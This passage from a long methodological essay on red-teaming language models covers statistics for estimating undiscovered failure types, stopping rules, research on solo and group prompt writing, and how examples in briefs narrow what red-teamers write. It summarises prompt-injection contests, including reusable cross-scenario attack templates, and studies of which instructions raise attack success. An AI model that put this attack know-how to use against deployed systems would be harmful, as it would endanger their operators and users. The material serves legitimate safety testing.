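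One writer may bring several new categories at once, so the Good-Turing estimate is not the chance that the next writer finds anything new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) solves this by counting the samples that contain at least one category found in no other sample. If five of 40 writers supplied all 12 of those categories, the chance is 5/40, or 12.5%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's, and testers who relied on Good-Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time. Attacks that combine several techniques need the same correction.

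Writers who influence one another are harder to correct for. If a trick spreads through a chat group, it stops looking rare, even when the team counts by writer. The team would have to keep writers apart or treat the group as a single source.

Changes of strategy can bias the estimate in either direction. A program that settles into exploiting known weaknesses will find fewer new categories than its early results suggest, while one that learns from its successes may become more likely to reach new failures. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn from their successes. Someone who trusted those estimators might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk down to the acceptable level. Many automated red-teaming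 programs also adapt. *CART* (2026), in which each test helps determine the next, states that its results don't estimate failure rates in real deployment.

Coding also affects estimates of unseen categories more than it affects most diversity scores, because the estimates depend on the smallest categories. If a second coder split two of the two-prompt categories into four one-prompt categories, the number of categories seen would rise only from 30 to 32, but Chao1 would rise from 42 to 64. Ecologists also have this problem. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

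*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. When the simulated gaps in the logs depended on one another, the 95% intervals often missed the true count, and nothing in the output indicated the error. Red teams that use this method therefore have to check independence by looking at how they worked.

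### What no estimate can reach

All these estimates apply only to failures that the generator could have found. Böhme compares this limit to that of a net, which can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. Anthropic's crowdworkers never asked for harmful code, so a low estimate of what remained to be found after their 38,961 attacks would have shown only that similar workers with similar instructions were unlikely to find much more.

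*ARES* (2026) claims more than its evidence supports. After the researchers repaired a model, their red-teaming program's discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, which they say validates the "comprehensiveness" of the repair. The fall shows only that this particular program now finds far less. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the equivalent claim for software more carefully, saying that the estimated risk applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient.

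A rare failure may also be the worst one. This doesn't bias the 6% estimate, but it makes the estimate a poor measure of danger, since a single weapons failure could matter more than all the insults in the set. A failure type that accounts for 1% of successful attacks has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200 independent successful attacks.

The team can include severity in the Good-Turing estimate by giving each category a weight and adding up the weights of those that appear exactly once. Suppose eight of the 12 have a weight of 1, three have a weight of 5 and one has a weight of 25. The total is 48, so the next success should add 48/200, or 0.24, points of new severity on average. More than half of this comes from one prompt, so the estimate is very unstable. If no severe category had appeared exactly once, the estimate would include nothing for severe failures. The team should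 search for the most serious harms directly and not rely on an estimate to rule them out.

### Unseen-species methods and language models

Several recent papers apply these estimators to language models, but for other purposes. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems models can produce, including those they haven't yet produced. *UCS* (2026) uses a smoothed version of Good-Turing to choose examples for a model's prompt, because the plain formula becomes unstable when extrapolated far beyond the observed sample.

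*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) is closer to safety testing. It estimates how often a deployed machine-learning system will encounter situations with too little supporting data, including those that never appeared in the data. The paper describes defining a situation, its equivalent of a species, as a key step. For adversarial prompts, the equivalent step is choosing the categories.

None of these papers estimates how many types of failure a red team has missed. Theodoro mentions an earlier use of capture-recapture to estimate the completeness of an LLM security audit, which is probably the nearest precedent. Theodoro also mentions a study that used it to count labelling errors with several model judges, where the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count.

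*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 attempts to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. It does not predict how many new kinds of failure those attempts will reveal.

A red team could test the estimators on its own data with little extra work by using the first 30 writers to forecast how many new categories the next 10 will find, then comparing the forecast with the result. Repeating this with the writers in random order would show how much of the error came from chance. If the error is different in the original order, the writers' strategy might have changed over time.

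### A stopping rule

Software testers have proposed several stopping rules. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. Another proposal is to trust an estimate of the total only after the number of types that appear once has fallen to the number that appear twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test this idea and describe the maximum reachable coverage of real programs as an open problem. In the red-team example, f₁ is still twice f₂, so the team would have to continue under the second rule.

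A stopping rule for red teaming needs to specify who or what writes the prompts, how coders sort them and how much each harm matters, because changing any of these changes when the team should stop. The team should set the rule before collecting the prompts. The thresholds below are illustrative because no study has established good ones.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | Paid adults who work alone for one hour, with fixed instructions and no access to one another's prompts |
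| Target and judge | One fixed model version, with two people confirming each success |
| Coding scheme | Harm topic combined with tactic, with new categories allowed and each category counted once per writer |
| Severity weights | 1 for insults, 5 for fraud, 25 for weapons |
| When to check | After every 10 writers |
| When to stop | At two checks in a row, the next writer has less than a 10% chance of finding a new category and should add less than 0.5 points of new severity |
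| Final check | A different generator gets a fixed budget, and the search resumes if it finds any new failure with a weight of 25 |

Suppose 60 writers have taken part, 12 categories were each reached by only one writer, and five writers account for all 12. The chance that the next writer finds something new is 5/60, or 8.3%, which meets the first condition. But with the earlier severity weights, the next writer is expected to add 48/60, or 0.8 points, so the team continues. Requiring two checks in a row makes the team less likely to stop just because one batch happened to meet the conditions.

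The final check is to collect prompts from a different generator, because the estimates cover only failures that the first one could find. If the first generator was a group of people, the second could be an attack program or people with different expertise. Many new failures from the second would mean that the first had stopped finding new failures while many of the model's weaknesses remained undiscovered.

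## Collecting prompts from people: alone, in groups or pooled

A red team that wants to find more kinds of failure can have its prompt writers work together or separately. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in the 1957 edition of *Applied Imagination* that people typically have twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. Most experiments that have tested this claim suggest that people have more ideas when they work alone.

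Participants in these experiments mostly suggested solutions to social problems or invented products. No published experiment appears to have compared adversarial prompts from people working alone with those from people working in groups, so the advice for red teams below is extrapolated from these experiments unless it comes from a red-teaming event.

### Real groups and nominal groups

Taylor, Berry and Block published the first test in 1958. Twelve groups of four men and 48 men working alone tried to solve the same three problems under Osborn's rules. The researchers then randomly sorted the 48 individuals into 12 "nominal groups" of four. They pooled the ideas within each nominal group and removed duplicates, so that an idea several members had would count only once. A nominal group shows what four people would produce if meeting neither helped nor hindered them. The nominal groups produced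 nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them and tied in the other four. All four ties were in experiments with pairs, but in a fifth experiment with pairs, the nominal pairs did better. One experiment compared groups of five, seven and nine people, and the nominal groups' lead grew with group size.

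In *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963) recruited working professionals instead of students. The participants were 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff from the company now called 3M. Each person worked on some problems alone and on others in a group of four, and the nominal groups again produced more ideas.

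The comparison seems fair even though groups have less speaking time. Four people who work alone for 15 minutes have an hour between them, while a group of four has to share 15 minutes, but groups don't seem to run out of time. In one of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, talk filled only 73% of the session, and in another, groups had expressed more than 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 of the 15 minutes.

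### Free riding, fear of evaluation and waiting to speak

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why real groups produce fewer ideas. They tested three explanations:

- Free riding means leaving the work to others, which is tempting when nobody will know who contributed what.
- Fear of evaluation makes people keep ideas to themselves in case others think badly of them.
- Production blocking is the loss of ideas caused by having to wait for others to speak.

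The first experiment tested free riding. Forty-eight boys from a German high school had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers told half the boys that each person's output would be assessed, and the other half that the pooled output of four people would be assessed. If free riding were the main problem, individual assessment should have brought the real groups close to the nominal ones.

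| | Assessed individually | Assessed as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Real groups | 32.3 ideas | 23.7 ideas |
| Nominal groups | 84.3 ideas | 64.7 ideas |

Individual assessment helped, but real groups still produced far fewer ideas than nominal groups. Whether people worked alone or together accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment accounted for about 8%.

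The second experiment tested fear of evaluation in 36 students who all worked alone. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, and others believed that psychology classes would watch them on video. Students in both of these conditions produced an average of about 26 ideas per topic over four topics, compared with 47 when nobody seemed to be watching. The effect is large, but it doesn't show that fear of evaluation is what limits the number of ideas groups produce.

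Diehl and Stroebe combined the two manipulations in a third experiment with 64 students. If people in groups are already anxious about being judged, adding judges should do less harm to groups than to individuals. The results leaned slightly that way, but the difference was far from significant. With only two groups of four in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Averaged over all conditions, nominal groups produced 82 ideas and real groups 41.

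The fourth experiment is the most informative because it made people wait to speak without putting them in a group. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some worked in ordinary groups of four and some worked alone. The rest sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of lights, one for each of four people. A person's light came on when they spoke and went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. In two conditions, participants could speak only when all the lights were off. In a third, they saw the lights but could ignore them.

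| Condition | Had to wait | Heard the others | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Working alone | No | No | 106.0 |

People who could speak at any time produced more than twice as many ideas as people who had to wait. Hearing the others made no significant difference, so distraction by their ideas can't explain much of the loss. Fear of what the others will think can't explain much of it either, because people without earphones knew that nobody in their group could hear them.

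The experiment had only three groups of four per condition, which is enough to detect a twofold difference but not one much smaller. The researchers also gave different instructions, telling people who had to obey the lights that they were part of a group and people who could ignore them that they were working individually. Some free riding could therefore have contributed to the difference, as Diehl and Stroebe acknowledge.

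A later master's thesis, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), also found that having to wait reduces the number of ideas people produce. It tested 171 students in groups of three, and groups with little blocking produced significantly more ideas than groups with a lot. Outside evaluation had no significant adverse effect.

### How waiting interferes with thinking

Waiting greatly reduces the number of ideas people produce even when there is time to spare, and the reason isn't obvious. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so they stop developing new ones while they wait. They also suggested that people are less motivated in a group, where they can relax and let others talk, than alone, where they have to fill the whole session.

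Later research focused on memory. Nijstad and Stroebe proposed that a person uses a cue to search memory and then produces a run of related ideas from what comes to mind. When the run ends, the person needs a new cue. Someone asked about unemployment might start with schools, give three ideas about training, and then move on to taxes. Having to wait can interrupt a run or prevent the person from starting another.

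*Production blocking and idea generation* (Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, 2003) tested this in three experiments that imposed delays on individuals at computer terminals. Relatively long delays disrupted the organisation of people's ideas, and unpredictable delays reduced flexibility. The second effect matters especially for red teams, because it suggests that taking turns makes a set of prompts narrower as well as smaller.

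Red-teamers who work alone may also have to wait, because a target model takes a varying amount of time to reply. If those pauses act like the delays in the experiments, red-teamers would produce more varied prompts by drafting a batch before sending any. But they couldn't learn from each reply before writing the next prompt, and attacks that build up over several turns can't be drafted entirely in advance.

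In a 1991 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, Mullen, Johnson and Salas also found that brainstorming groups produced much less than nominal groups, but they explained the loss differently. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was in the room, and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. It was also greater when members of the nominal groups had been alone rather than working separately in the same room. They concluded that this pattern strongly supported social explanations, gave only marginal support to procedural ones such as blocking, and contradicted free riding.

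Critics replied that the meta-analysis could not support this conclusion because it relied on fairly few studies, which had varied only a few things. Two of its findings also fit blocking well, because members of a larger group wait longer for a turn and people who write don't wait at all. Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment is better evidence about the cause because it changed the waiting directly. For a red team, both explanations lead to much the same advice, which is to let people write in private without a supervisor watching.

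### Quality is less clear than quantity

The evidence that nominal groups have better ideas is weaker. Nominal groups scored higher in all six earlier studies that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but a sum mostly reflects the number of ideas. Diehl and Stroebe found no consistent pattern for average quality, the number of good ideas or the number of original ones. Results sometimes differed even between topics in the same study.

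In their own first experiment, average originality and feasibility did not differ significantly between real and nominal groups. Nominal groups produced more good ideas than real groups (13.3 against 3.0 with individual assessment, and 5.7 against 2.0 with group assessment). Much of this advantage came from quantity, since the number of good ideas correlated at .82 with the total number of ideas. Thompson (2003), in *Improving the Creativity of Organizational Work Groups*, agrees with Osborn on one point, that quantity often leads to quality.

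Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to teams. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) describes a patent study in which Singh and Fleming judged inventions by how often later patents cited them. Inventors who collaborated had fewer poor inventions and more very good ones than those who worked alone. But patents don't record how many hours each inventor or team spent, so we can't tell from the study whether the same people would have done better separately. Developing an invention also involves much more than having the idea.

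A red team often wants to find many kinds of failure, so it has more reason than a product designer to value a large number of distinct ideas. But none of these studies shows that people working alone write prompts that are more likely to get past a target model.

### Typing, writing and meeting later

If waiting is the problem, one remedy is to let everybody contribute at once. In electronic brainstorming, people type ideas on their own computers and can usually see what others have typed. In brainwriting, each person writes a few ideas on a sheet and passes it to the next person, who adds more.

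Psychologists agree more about the benefit of not having to take turns than about the benefit of sharing ideas. In a 1974 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe describe, groups of three produced more ideas when each member wrote down their own than when they dictated them to a recorder. The 1991 meta-analysis also found a smaller productivity loss when groups wrote their ideas down. Neither result shows that passing sheets around works better than writing alone.

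Researchers have had a similar dispute about groups that brainstorm electronically. A 1993 paper by Dennis and Valacich had the subtitle "More heads are better than one". In 1999, Pinsonneault, Barki, Gallupe and Hoppen called the productivity of such groups an illusion in the subtitle of *Electronic Brainstorming*, and Dennis and Valacich published a reply the same year. In *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis and Williams (2008) analysed how results depended on group size across 21 articles. A red team reading claims about electronic brainstorming software should check whether it was compared with a nominal group, because a group that takes turns is easy to outperform.

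The remaining remedy is to work alone first and meet afterwards. Girotra and colleagues tested it with 44 students from a product design course. In 11 groups of four, the students invented products for makers of sporting goods and dormitory furnishings. Each group used the team method for one task, working together for 30 minutes, and the hybrid method for the other, working alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20.

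| | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Average business value of all ideas, from 1 to 10 | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average business value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Average business value of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

The hybrid method produced 2.4 times as many ideas. A panel of 41 business students also rated them slightly higher on average, and the difference was much larger for the five best ideas. A second panel of 88 potential customers gave similar results on these measures. The number of ideas may overstate the method's advantage, though, since Girotra and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates, and four people working separately are likely to repeat one another.

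Groups were bad at choosing their best ideas. The five ideas that hybrid groups chose had no more business value than the five that teams chose, although the customers preferred the hybrid groups' choices. Under either method, groups' rankings of their own ideas correlated at less than 0.2 with the panels' rankings. A red team therefore shouldn't choose which prompts to discard in a meeting.

The experiment also tested Osborn's advice to build on other people's ideas. Three judges labelled each product idea on three dimensions, such as product type and main benefit, and counted how many labels it shared with the previous idea. Consecutive ideas were slightly more alike in teams (2.41 shared labels against 2.20), but groups that built on earlier ideas more did not produce more ideas. Ideas that built on the previous one were no better on average, and in one analysis they were worse.

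The study shows that starting alone is better than meeting from the start, but not that meeting afterwards is better than continuing alone, because no group worked alone for all 30 minutes. Diehl and Stroebe suggested a similar order, but proposed using the meeting to discuss and evaluate ideas, not to produce them.

Despite this evidence, group brainstorming remains very popular. Byron writes that organisations use it by default to look for new ideas, but that they misuse Osborn's method.

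### Copying and concentration in public red-team events

Public red-teaming contests are closer to the task of collecting adversarial prompts, though none randomly assigned people to work alone or together. They show that many people can still produce a set of prompts dominated by a few ideas.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a $40,000 prize pool in which 464 people used prompt injections to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. After the organisers removed exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, 271,588 attempts remained, of which 8,648 succeeded. The paper reports that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, much as about 50 workers did in Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

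The organisers also looked for templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. They linked successful attacks with an embedding similarity above 0.8 and found five clusters. The largest contained 63 attacks, all written by one person, that presented the task as a simulation. It covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Three more clusters, with 18, 11 and six attacks, each came from one person. The fifth contained 19 attacks from nine people.

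So most of these near-copies came from people reusing their own work, and keeping writers apart would not prevent that. The fifth cluster could be the result of copying, but the organisers point out that participants may have written similar templates because they already knew the same techniques.

Counting successes hides this repetition. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts for every model, but this may not reflect a steady supply of new ideas. For two models, successes rose much faster once participants discovered templates that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues were unsure how to remove duplicates when one participant used the same strategy many times, so they left those attempts in.

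*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes another contest, in which participants attacked an email assistant. The contest received 461,640 submissions, but only 208,095 unique prompts (45%). Much of this repetition may not be a problem, since participants could try one prompt on several levels. The organisers also note that some prompts may not have been attacks, because participants could send harmless messages to observe the defences.

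Copying between teams is easier to see in a contest that did not involve prompts. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a search for triggers hidden in forecasting models for the European Space Agency. Several teams reused a code notebook that one participant had made public. Sharing can raise everyone's score, but ten teams may then represent only one approach.

Contest rules can discourage variety even without copying. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a contest with 11 challenges. At least one challenge was solved by 217 people, and 72 solved them all. A challenge counted as solved once a player captured its hidden "flag", so players had little reason to look for a second method.

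A more promising example is the 2024 red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by a winner from a Georgetown University research centre, explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the model's published description. This rule rewards finding flaws the developers don't already know about, although two participants could still report the same one.

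### A plan for a red-team session

The plan below has 12 writers, a scheme of ten harm topics and eight tactics, and two sessions on different days. The numbers are only examples.

| Stage | What happens | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Solo writing, 45 minutes | Writers work in private, without seeing one another's prompts | Strong for the number of ideas on other tasks, but untested on adversarial prompts |
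| Pooling, between sessions | Coders who don't know the writers merge copies and label each prompt's topic and tactic | Standard in brainstorming experiments, which usually merge copies without labelling cells |
| Filling gaps, 45 minutes | Three groups of four work on the combinations that nobody reached | Untested, even on other tasks, by the experiments described here |
| Selection | The team runs every distinct prompt on the target model, and independent judges label the replies | Groups were poor judges of product ideas |

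In the solo stage, the organisers should record who wrote each prompt and tell the writers that distinct ideas will be counted. Individual assessment raised output in Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment. But nobody should watch the writers or rate their prompts in front of others, because the apparent presence of judges nearly halved output in the second experiment.

Embarrassment could be a particular problem with adversarial prompts. The students in that second experiment had somewhat fewer ideas on politically awkward topics, though the difference was only marginally significant and those topics may have been harder. People who are asked to write racist or sexual requests have more reason to hold back than those students did. Code names would let the organisers count each person's ideas without colleagues learning who wrote them.

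Each writer should probably get two or three topics instead of all ten. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of research, reports that exploring a category of ideas deeply led to more original ideas. The pooled set can still be broad if different writers explore different topics. At least two writers should have each topic, so that the team can see which failures they find independently.

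Suppose the writers produce 240 prompts, which the coders reduce to 150 distinct ideas in 46 of the 80 cells. The coders remove nine of the 34 empty cells because they judge that these make no sense. That leaves 25 for the second session, so two groups get eight each and one gets nine. The most severe harms should come first.

Group members should start by writing prompts for the group's cells separately, perhaps for ten minutes, before anybody reads them out. This avoids most of the waiting. The group can then discuss why a cell is empty. Someone who knows about fraud may help someone who knows an unusual tactic, and this exchange is the main reason to meet. The organisers should show the groups only the names of the empty cells, since seeing finished prompts can lead writers to the same ideas.

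The team should use only the solo prompts to estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered, since the groups deliberately avoid known cells. It should make a separate estimate for each topic because the writers have assigned topics.

### Paying for ideas without paying for copies

Paying people per prompt encourages them to reuse templates, as apparently happened with Anthropic's crowdworkers. Paying per success can have the same effect, because a template that has worked once is a safe way to earn the next bonus. Paying for each new cell seems better, but a writer can still reuse one template for every topic.

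Suppose a writer takes one tactic through ten topics and writes 20 prompts. A second writer produces eight prompts, each with a new topic and a new tactic. (For simplicity, both can choose from the full list of topics.)

| Payment rule | One tactic, ten topics | Eight topics, eight tactics |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 per prompt | $10 | $4 |
| $2 per cell reached | $20 | $16 |
| $2 per prompt whose topic and tactic are both new for that writer | $2 | $16 |

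Only the last rule clearly favours the second writer. It is too strict for writers with only two or three assigned topics. A bonus for each new tactic within a topic would work better for them. In either case, the bonus should compare a writer's prompts only with that writer's own earlier ones. Writers who work apart can't know what others have written, and the team needs their independent repeats to estimate coverage.

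A fixed fee should make up most of the pay. Girotra and colleagues did not pay their students because earlier research had found that outside rewards can limit creativity. Red-teaming is often unpleasant work that deserves payment, but a large bonus might lead writers to spend their time working out how the coders assign labels. None of these rules appears to have been tested on adversarial prompts.

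In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) note that researchers have not fully examined how domain experts, red-teamers, users and automated tools collaborate in the workplace.

A red team could test the least certain part of the plan during its second session. Half the writers, chosen at random, would work in groups and the rest alone, all with the same empty cells and time limit. The organisers would form nominal groups from the people who worked alone, merge duplicate prompts, and compare how many cells the real and nominal groups filled with valid prompts and with successful ones. With 12 writers, groups of three would give only two real groups and two nominal ones, so the team would need to combine results from many sessions to detect any but a very large difference.

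## How examples and instructions narrow what gets written

If a brief contains a sample attack, many of the red-teamers who read it may write something similar, even if they work separately. Psychologists call this fixation, which means that a person's new ideas stay close to examples they have seen or to their own earlier ideas. In the psychologists' experiments, people designed products, toys or imaginary animals, so applying the results to adversarial prompts is extrapolation. The instruction study by Feffer and colleagues and Google DeepMind's STAR project, both described below, did use adversarial prompts.

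### Copying from examples

In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked student designers to work alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) recounts that both groups produced a similar number of designs, but the designs of students who had seen the picture were more like it. A later experiment in the series also found less flexibility and originality. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that the effect appeared with four problems and that designers copied even flawed features, including some that broke the requirements of the brief.

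Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, used more open-ended tasks, giving 94 students 20 minutes to invent toys and 20 minutes to invent creatures for an Earth-like planet. Before each task, 50 of the students looked at three examples for 90 seconds, and the other 44 sat quietly. The example toys all included a ball, electronics and a lot of physical activity, and the example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail.

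| | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toys per person | 2.82 | 2.90 |
| Toys with a ball | 11% | 31% |
| Toys with a lot of physical activity | 23% | 39% |
| Toys with electronics | 30% | 35% |
| Creatures per person | 2.95 | 3.08 |
| Creatures with antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Creatures with a tail | 15% | 37% |
| Creatures with four legs | 14% | 19% |

Fluency hardly differed between the groups, so a count of ideas would have missed the effect. In a second experiment, a 23-minute task between seeing the examples and starting to draw did not significantly reduce the copying. In a third, students told to make their ideas very different from the examples copied just as much, while students told to follow the examples copied more. The copying therefore seems mostly unintentional, and a line such as "please don't just imitate these" is unlikely to prevent it.

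People can copy a feature from an example and still produce varied designs, such as three otherwise unrelated toys that each include a ball. Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1996), in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, found the same conformity in three experiments, but the total output and elaborateness of the designs gave no evidence that examples had limited creativity more generally. A red team should check whether prompts that share a phrase with an example also share its topic and tactic.

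Counting copied features can underestimate an example's influence. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, showed people example creatures whose common features suggested hostility. The participants then drew creatures with hostile features that none of the examples had. Three sample prompts about violence might similarly lead red-teamers to write about other violent topics, even if they copy none of the wording.

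Seeing other people's ideas can narrow what someone writes, just as a researcher's examples can. In 2011, Kohn and Smith reported that people who exchanged ideas while brainstorming conformed to what they had read and explored fewer categories, an effect they called "collaborative fixation." This is another reason to let red-teamers write before they see one another's prompts.

### Looking for inspiration in an image generator

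Red-teamers who feel stuck may ask an AI system for ideas. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested something similar with 60 people who had some visual design experience. Each saw an example robot with 14 distinctive features, then had 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind and intelligent chatbot. Twenty had no further help, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney.

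The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical sketch shared about 24% of the robot's features when people had no help, 33% when they had image search and 35% when they had Midjourney. The difference between the two tools is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so looking at pictures of any kind may explain most of the effect.

The paper also reports fewer, less varied and less original ideas among Midjourney users, but this evidence is weaker. Midjourney users drew 92 of the 277 sketches, almost exactly a third. Their originality was about 0.83, compared with 0.86 for people without help, which the researchers call a negligible difference. They estimate an 86% probability that Midjourney reduced variety.

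People's requests to Midjourney help explain the fixation. Of 117 requests, 44% contained a word from the brief and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or a misspelling of it. Humanoid robots appeared in 44% of the resulting images. Sketches tended to have more of the example's features when the images just before them also had more (a correlation of .56).

Some participants avoided copying the example robot but copied Midjourney's images instead, which the researchers call fixation displacement. One typed "goddess" into Midjourney and then drew three similar women's faces. These sketches scored low on fixation because they had little in common with the example, even though they were repetitive. If red-teamers consult a chatbot, the team should compare their prompts with the chatbot's suggestions as well as with the examples in the brief.

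### Experience doesn't prevent fixation

*Idea fixation in design* notes that Jansson and Smith tested professional engineers as well as senior engineering students, and that the professionals also copied from examples. According to Ward, Patterson and colleagues, design engineers copied even when told not to. *How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* (Baigelenov, Shukla and Parsons, 2025) cites several later studies that found fixation among professionals and experts.

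How much people fixate may depend on their profession, since mechanical engineers seem to fixate more than industrial designers. Baigelenov and colleagues also cite the design researcher Nigel Cross, who argues that fixation isn't always bad and that expert designers often work in a way that resembles it. An experienced red-teamer who returns to a trusted tactic may be using time well if the goal is to break one model quickly, but the habit is a problem if the goal is a varied set of prompts.

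### One word in the brief

Instructions can influence people even without examples. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, gave 42 postgraduates an hour to design a health and fitness app from a list of 25 features. Half read the features as "ideas" that the system "might" include, and the other half read them as "requirements" that it "shall" include. Judges rated each design for originality and practicality without knowing which list the designer had read.

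Designs from the "ideas" group were more original but less practical than those from the "requirements" group. The effect on originality was large, with a Cliff's delta of −0.49. If we pick one design at random from each group, the chance that the "ideas" design is more original is 49 percentage points higher than the chance that it is less original. A second experiment with 34 students compared "ideas" with requirements sorted by priority, and the combined results showed the same pattern.

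Practicality roughly corresponds to an adversarial prompt's success, so a stricter brief could plausibly produce attacks that work more often but resemble one another. However, the experiment used app designs by students, and each student made only one, so it measured originality and not how varied each person's ideas were.

### Instructions for simulated red-teamers

Feffer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on red-teaming instructions in their 2026 paper. From the 228 exercises and methods in their review, they identified 13 ways in which instructions differ. Some name a single harm and define it in detail, for example, while others only ask for bad behaviour. The researchers then tested several of these differences in a simulation:

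1. They took five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.
2. A language model rewrote each one for three areas of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of specificity. The least specific version named only the area, such as physical harm. The middle version named a part of it, such as loss of life, and the most specific added a particular request. This made 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 instruction sets.
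3. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each instruction set. PAIR, a program that repeatedly rewrites an attack in response to the target's replies, then refined them.
4. They used the attacks on five target models, for a total of 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500. After they removed technical failures, 20,812 remained.
5. Another model rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

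| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 0.217 with, 0.144 without |
| Definitions of harm | 0.151 with, 0.187 without |
| Length | 0.180 short, 0.149 medium, 0.192 long |
| Specificity | 0.183 low, 0.161 medium, 0.173 high |

Instruction length was the strongest predictor of attack success. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better after controlling for the other properties. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply material for a convincing pretext, while medium ones restrict the attacker without helping it enough. They support this with a few sample attacks, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

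The effect of specificity varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. Success fell with each increase in specificity for autonomy (0.192, 0.189, 0.153) and physical harm (0.146, 0.131, 0.125). Only for psychological harm did it fall and then rise at the most specific level (0.207, 0.160, 0.227). Naming a severe physical harm may trigger a well-trained refusal, whereas a vague instruction leaves the attacker room to find a request the model is less likely to refuse.

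The researchers repeated the study with a stronger commercial model, once as the target and once as the attacker. The main patterns mostly held, though attacks succeeded less often when the stronger model was the target and more often when it was the attacker.

### Why the result for examples is uncertain

Feffer and colleagues systematically assigned the area of harm and the specificity, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Only the Anthropic and UK instructions had examples, and only the Meta and UK ones had definitions. Comparing 0.217 with 0.144 therefore means comparing two documents with three others, and the documents also differed in purpose, audience and tone. Gray Swan's instructions, for instance, were for security professionals testing computer systems.

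The evidence about examples and definitions is limited because the thousands of attacks came from only five documents. With the stronger attacker, neither examples (p = 0.083) nor definitions (p = 0.182) had a significant effect on the main test when the analysis adjusted for other differences between the documents. The researchers removed this adjustment because it overlapped with the two properties, and both effects became highly significant. But without the adjustment, the analysis treats every attack from one document as separate evidence about examples, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

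The "examples" also differ from those in the fixation experiments. Anthropic's instructions listed four suggestions, such as asking for help with something illegal, and encouraged people to make up their own. A list of different topics might broaden what people write, while three finished prompts might narrow it. The attackers were also language models, which may not respond to examples as people do.

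### An experiment on success and variety together

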